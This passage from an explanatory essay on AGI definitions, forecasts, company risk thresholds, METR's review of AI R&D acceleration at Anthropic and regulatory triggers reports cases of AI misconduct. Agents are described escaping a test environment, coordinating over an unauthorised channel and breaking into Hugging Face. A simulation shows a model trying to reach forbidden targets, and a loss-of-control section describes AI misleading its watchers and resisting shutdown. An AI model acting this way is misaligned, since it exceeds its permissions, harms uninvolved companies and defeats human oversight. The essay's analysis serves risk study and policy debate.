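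There is little evidence so far that the proof changed forecast dates for AGI. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, which connects the change with the scientific results of late November. The timing fits, but METR's report had also come out only weeks before and may have influenced him. Legg's standard, roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks, is also much easier to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's. On 1 December Sam Altman predicted that people's expectations of AI would change completely before 2028, according to Business Standard (2026). He named no milestone, so his prediction will be hard to disprove. The survey and Metaculus figures above all date from before the autumn, so they can't show any effect of the proof.

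A forecaster who doubts that tests such as FrontierMath measure progress towards general ability could see a perfect FrontierMath score and still expect AGI in the 2040s. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher FrontierMath scores. But it adds that this doubt can also lead a person to a late date, and Epoch sees it as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

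### Disagreement about words and about the world

If one milestone includes everything another requires, it can't arrive first. This rule helps test whether different definitions explain a gap between two forecasts. A top-expert-dominating AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in nearly every non-physical occupation, so it would come very close to meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. It should therefore arrive at about the same time as the institute's milestone, or later. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the institute's experts put the apparently easier milestone in 2050.

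Wording can explain some of that gap. "Every occupation" is stricter than "virtually all tasks", and a single hard-to-automate occupation might take years. The AI Futures dates also assume that nobody slows AI down, and the experts answered six months before METR's report. But Lifland's median was already 2035 in January 2026, 15 years earlier than the experts' date. Most of the gap probably comes from a real disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

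Comparing forecasts milestone by milestone can also shrink a disagreement. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking his numbers for the automated coder and for AI that dominates top experts, he found that he was close to Lifland on both, with a somewhat earlier date for the first and a later one for the second. A single date for "AGI" would have hidden this, because the two differences were in opposite directions.

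In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the evidence behind the short forecasts. Many of these forecasts rely on the length of task that AI can finish, measured by how long the task takes a person. Naam argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter pieces of real work. In OpenAI's data, he says, the length of task that AI can finish with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted. Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration, hasn't published comparable detail, and Naam makes little use of its data. More data of this kind could settle the dispute, but agreeing on a definition of AGI would not.

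Even a clear outcome may not show who forecast better. Suppose Lifland gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and Mowshowitz gives it 45%, which fits what each has written. Its arrival that year would favour Lifland's forecast by only 60 to 45, and its absence would favour Mowshowitz's by only 55 to 40. Mowshowitz warns in a weekly post that critics will treat a quiet 2027 as proof that the worried forecasters were wrong. He advises people to prepare both for an upheaval that year and for reaching 2029 "while things look mostly normal".

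## Whether serious risk depends on generality

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra without having to decide whether it was an AGI. On 1 September 2026, two days before the launch, the company rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first it limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

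### Risk thresholds for one field at a time

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a set of rules OpenAI wrote for itself, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each field, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. A low rating in one field doesn't offset a high one in another, so a single Critical rating is enough to require safeguards during development. The required safeguards therefore depend on a model's highest rating, whereas whether it meets the more demanding definitions of AGI depends on its weakest field. A model with uneven abilities can fail those definitions and still count as highly dangerous.

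OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. On that test, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as a well-protected browser opened a file. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, but a Critical rating meant extra work and delay,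 which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave that possibility as one reason for strengthening safeguards throughout training. OpenAI's Astra model had also just solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for about $2,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). Those proofs could not trigger a rating because OpenAI's framework has no threshold for mathematics.

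Because Astra is a general-purpose model, restrictions on one ability affect the others. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that its safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Both routes to Critical require the model to work largely on its own, but a system can be dangerous without autonomy or breadth. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company reported that they had reversed one setting in a program that designs molecules, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of them, and making them would have taken chemists and equipment. But the program gave its users a dangerous list even though it could only design molecules.

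### AI research as the ability that could supply the others

AI research differs from chemistry or hacking because it produces new AI abilities. If a system were superhuman at AI research but poor at law, teaching and everything else, it could look for better ways to train AI in those fields, and its successors could continue the work. Its weaknesses might then soon disappear. This is the strongest case for "partial AGI" in the sense of a step toward AGI, one of the term's four meanings, because the system itself could do the remaining work.

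In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He meant a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, but the modern version of the argument requires superhuman ability only in AI research.

The argument can fail in two ways. AI research combines several skills, such as programming, choosing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results, so a system that excels at one may still slow the research because it is weak at another. A system may also be weak in some fields because they lack data or a clear measure of success, and a brilliant researcher can't always supply those by thinking harder.

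A big increase in research speed could be dangerous even if it never produced AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) explains that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's case that the risk was low because it left out the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

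### How much faster research at Anthropic has become

Anthropic's models reach its threshold for AI research when they speed up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one year. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

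METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The data included scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) give the main estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
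|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2, possibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across different ways of analysing the test scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's report on its model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate is very uncertain. If the speed rose from 1 to 1.9 in total, 80% of that increase would bring it to about 1.7. On this simple calculation, Anthropic had almost reached a factor of two in total but was further from it if only AI's contribution counts. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards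 Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thinks Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Crossing Anthropic's early warning threshold would not mean that a catastrophe was likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

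Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show competitors how to go faster. He may be right, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. It adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

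Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company as a whole might be only twice as productive. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 45%, the total time falls by about half. Making that 55% instantaneous would then raise the company's speed only to about 2.2 times the original. For the company to go much faster, AI would have to help with the rest, which may include the work it does worst. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

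OpenAI's experience seems different. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

### When acceleration would sustain itself

A doubling of speed doesn't show that AI progress has become self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Tom Cunningham works at METR, but the paper came out in September, seven weeks before METR's assessment.

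Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps it find improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + (b × c) > 1

- a is the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic improvement when algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving AI's help aside.
- b is the percentage change in AI's capabilities when algorithms become 1% more efficient.
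- c is the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic improvement when AI becomes 1% more capable.

To use invented numbers, if a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the total is 0.8. Each improvement then helps with the next, but growth gradually slows. If c rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up. In most industries a alone is well below 1 because new ideas become harder to find, so whether growth speeds up depends on how much AI's help adds.

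Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of about 2.4 and 15% to about 4. Because the 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and the gain has been rising, they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

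Their paper also gives a reason to doubt that superhuman AI research would quickly supply every missing ability. They distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad capabilities on which most economic effects depend. Better algorithms may improve the narrow capabilities much faster than the broad ones. AI research could then accelerate while the same system made little progress at nursing or management. Shortages of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could also weaken the feedback loop.

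The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which determines whether an improvement's effect grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next. If each improvement leads to 0.8 of another, the total effect levels off at five times the original. If the number is above 1, the total keeps growing. A system can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and it need not have reached any particular level of capability. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1. On this model, a developer could not use a verdict about AGI to determine whether the number was above or below 1.

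### Whether mathematical skill is evidence of skill at AI research

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, provides some direct evidence. It has language models propose changes to computer code and keeps the changes that score best. It found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method, which dated from 1969. It also made part of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. The same method therefore improved both mathematics and AI development, but in both cases it had a reliable score to optimize. The small effect on total training time also shows that the benefit can be small when AI improves only one part of a process.

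Mathematics and other technical skills may also improve together because they depend on the same training. According to The Geek's *OpenAI предложила ограничить мощность будущих нейросетей ради безопасности*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models began making significant progress in both mathematics and cybersecurity once their training reached a certain quality, and that the developers did not know beforehand which abilities would appear. If so, a jump in mathematics is a reason to test for jumps in other skills, though it would not mean that mathematical ability had caused them.

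AI research least resembles mathematics in tasks such as deciding which experiment deserves scarce computing power and interpreting ambiguous results. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did the engineering in two AI research projects, but the original researchers rejected the agents' conclusions. According to McCandlish, METR similarly concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Mathematical skill is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can derive and test algorithms, but much weaker evidence that it can run a research programme. Wang misses this distinction in his argument from difficulty because he treats AI research as a single task easier than the Riemann hypothesis.

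### Why loss of control may require breadth and autonomy

A person who misuses an AI can supply whatever it lacks, so one dangerous ability may be enough. The risk of misuse therefore depends mostly on the system's strongest dangerous ability. A system acting against people's wishes would have to do more itself. It might need to break into computers, obtain money, mislead the people watching it and respond when they try to shut it down. Because those people could concentrate on whatever it did worst, the risk of a lasting loss of control depends more on its weakest relevant ability.

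In 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, proposed that AGI should stand for "autonomous general intelligence". He would reserve the term for systems that are strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in one field, but it has little autonomy or breadth. A driverless taxi is autonomous but narrow. A chatbot that only answers questions can be broad and intelligent, but it does little on its own. Aguirre thinks people can keep control of systems like these, but that combining all three qualities would let AI replace people or escape their control.

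By his definition, a superhuman mathematician with no other abilities would be far from AGI. It would also be far from taking over anything, because it would lack basic skills such as writing a persuasive email. The argument is weaker for Astra, which already has broad abilities and can work alone for long periods. The fields where Astra is weak might not be the ones people would need to exploit. A system could also hire people to do what it can't, or deceive them into doing it.

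A brief loss of control requires a much narrower range of abilities than a lasting one. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to Exame. Their hacking skill and ability to work unsupervised were enough for this, but holding out against people determined to stop them would have been much harder.

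OpenAI now plans for both kinds of risk. Its safeguards for Astra are meant to stop people from using the model for attacks and the model from taking unauthorised actions, including during development. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging and suggests that a more capable model isn't always more dangerous, but it comes from OpenAI's own test of one kind of situation.

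### Narrow tools instead of one general agent

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future in which AI could do everything people do without any single system being an AGI. Many services would share the work, each with a limited task, a deadline and a budget. One might design circuits and another translate contracts, while others developed new services when people wanted them. Together they would be as broad as any AGI, but none would need long-term goals of its own.

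Drexler applied the same idea to AI research. One service could propose an algorithm, another could test it and a third could compare the results, so AI could improve rapidly without any system improving itself. If he is right, superhuman AI research could supply the missing abilities without creating an autonomous agent that has them all. People could still misuse the services, and progress could outpace safety work.

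Some researchers want developers to build AI this way on purpose. Aguirre calls for powerful tools that are strong in at most two of his three qualities, and for limits on computing power to keep companies from building systems with all three. A tool like AlphaProof, which accepts only statements in Lean, can't help anyone attack a power station. It also has far fewer abilities than a general system, so safety researchers have less to test and users are less likely to discover an ability that its developers missed.

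The main objection is that general-purpose models keep outcompeting narrow tools. AlphaProof needed its problems written in Lean, while Claude could work from Alpöge's half-formed ideas. A company can also sell the same general model to programmers, lawyers and students, and this revenue pays for more training than most narrow markets could. Narrow tools do best where the input and output have a fixed form, as with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes from amino acid sequences.

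Companies could instead give a general-purpose model a narrow assignment, which resembles Drexler's services from the outside. This is less safe because a limited task doesn't remove the model's other abilities. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents were assigned a cybersecurity test, but they could still communicate, divide up the work and attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. The objection from competition is strong as a prediction of what companies will build if left alone, but it doesn't rule out governments requiring something else.

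### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the arrival of AGI would have no special importance under any definition. They contrast it with the first nuclear explosion, which nobody could doubt and which changed the world at once. They think a company's announcement that it had built AGI would mark no comparable event and would give businesses and governments no particular reason to act.

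"AI as Normal Technology" argues that new technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because firms had to invent products, retrain workers and reorganise. The paper also distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it control. A model that is brilliant at hacking has little power without a network connection. The paper therefore rejects the idea of a critical level of capability beyond which people cannot stay in control.

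People who expect rapid change reply that AI research is an exception to slow adoption. An AI company can use a new model the day its training ends, without persuading customers or waiting for regulators. METR's work at Anthropic supports this, because part of the acceleration it measured came from unreleased models. Hospitals may take twenty years to reorganise around AI, while the companies that build it may take months. The distinction between capability and power is also less comforting when a model can escape on its own from the environment its developers put it in, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

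Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that even if research speeds up inside a company, its effects on the outside world will still be delayed. This is a good argument against predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker one against predictions of cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. The two sides could still agree that a declaration of AGI is a poor trigger for safety rules, since dangerous abilities may arrive before it and wide economic effects long after.

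### What existing and proposed rules use as triggers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making generality a legal condition. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's guidelines exclude, for example, a large model trained only to play chess. Narrow systems can still fall under other parts of the Act if people use them in sensitive areas, such as hiring.

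The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. At 10¹⁵ calculations a second each, 10,000 chips would take nearly 12 days to do that many. The Commission can also designate models below that line. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but the performance a given amount can produce changes quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 the training needed to match GPT-2's score at predicting text.

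Company thresholds concern abilities more directly, but companies choose them and judge their own models. Their thresholds for the speed of AI research also differ widely. Anthropic's is a doubling of that speed. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats a model as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes improvements between generations of models happen five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. If AI made research three times as fast, it would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's speed threshold.

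On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he thinks AI could accelerate its own development as early as 2027, but he didn't specify the initial limit or when it would take effect.

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, and if it always gives it 1/2, its perplexity is 2. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear if this figure falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't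 know what they would be. The measure is attractive because it could provide warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for.

| Trigger | Would it apply to a system superhuman only at mathematics? |
|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No, because it lacks significant generality |
| OpenAI's thresholds by field | Only if its mathematics gave it dangerous ability in a listed field |
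| Anthropic's threshold for AI research | Only if it made the company's research twice as fast |
| Pachocki's proposed limits | Unclear, since it might not predict text at all |

All four could apply to a general-purpose model that is best at mathematics, such as Claude, for reasons mostly unrelated to its ability to prove theorems.

Exame points out two problems with a rule based on perplexity. Companies measure perplexity on different data, so their scores aren't comparable, and training after the initial stage can make a model much more capable without changing its initial score. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, for example, could make a model far better at finding proofs or software flaws while it stays under a perplexity limit. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

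Sam Altman backed the proposal and linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The accord relies on the companies to regulate themselves and isn't legally enforceable. Unless governments make the limits law, a developer that exceeded one would mainly face disapproval from its competitors.
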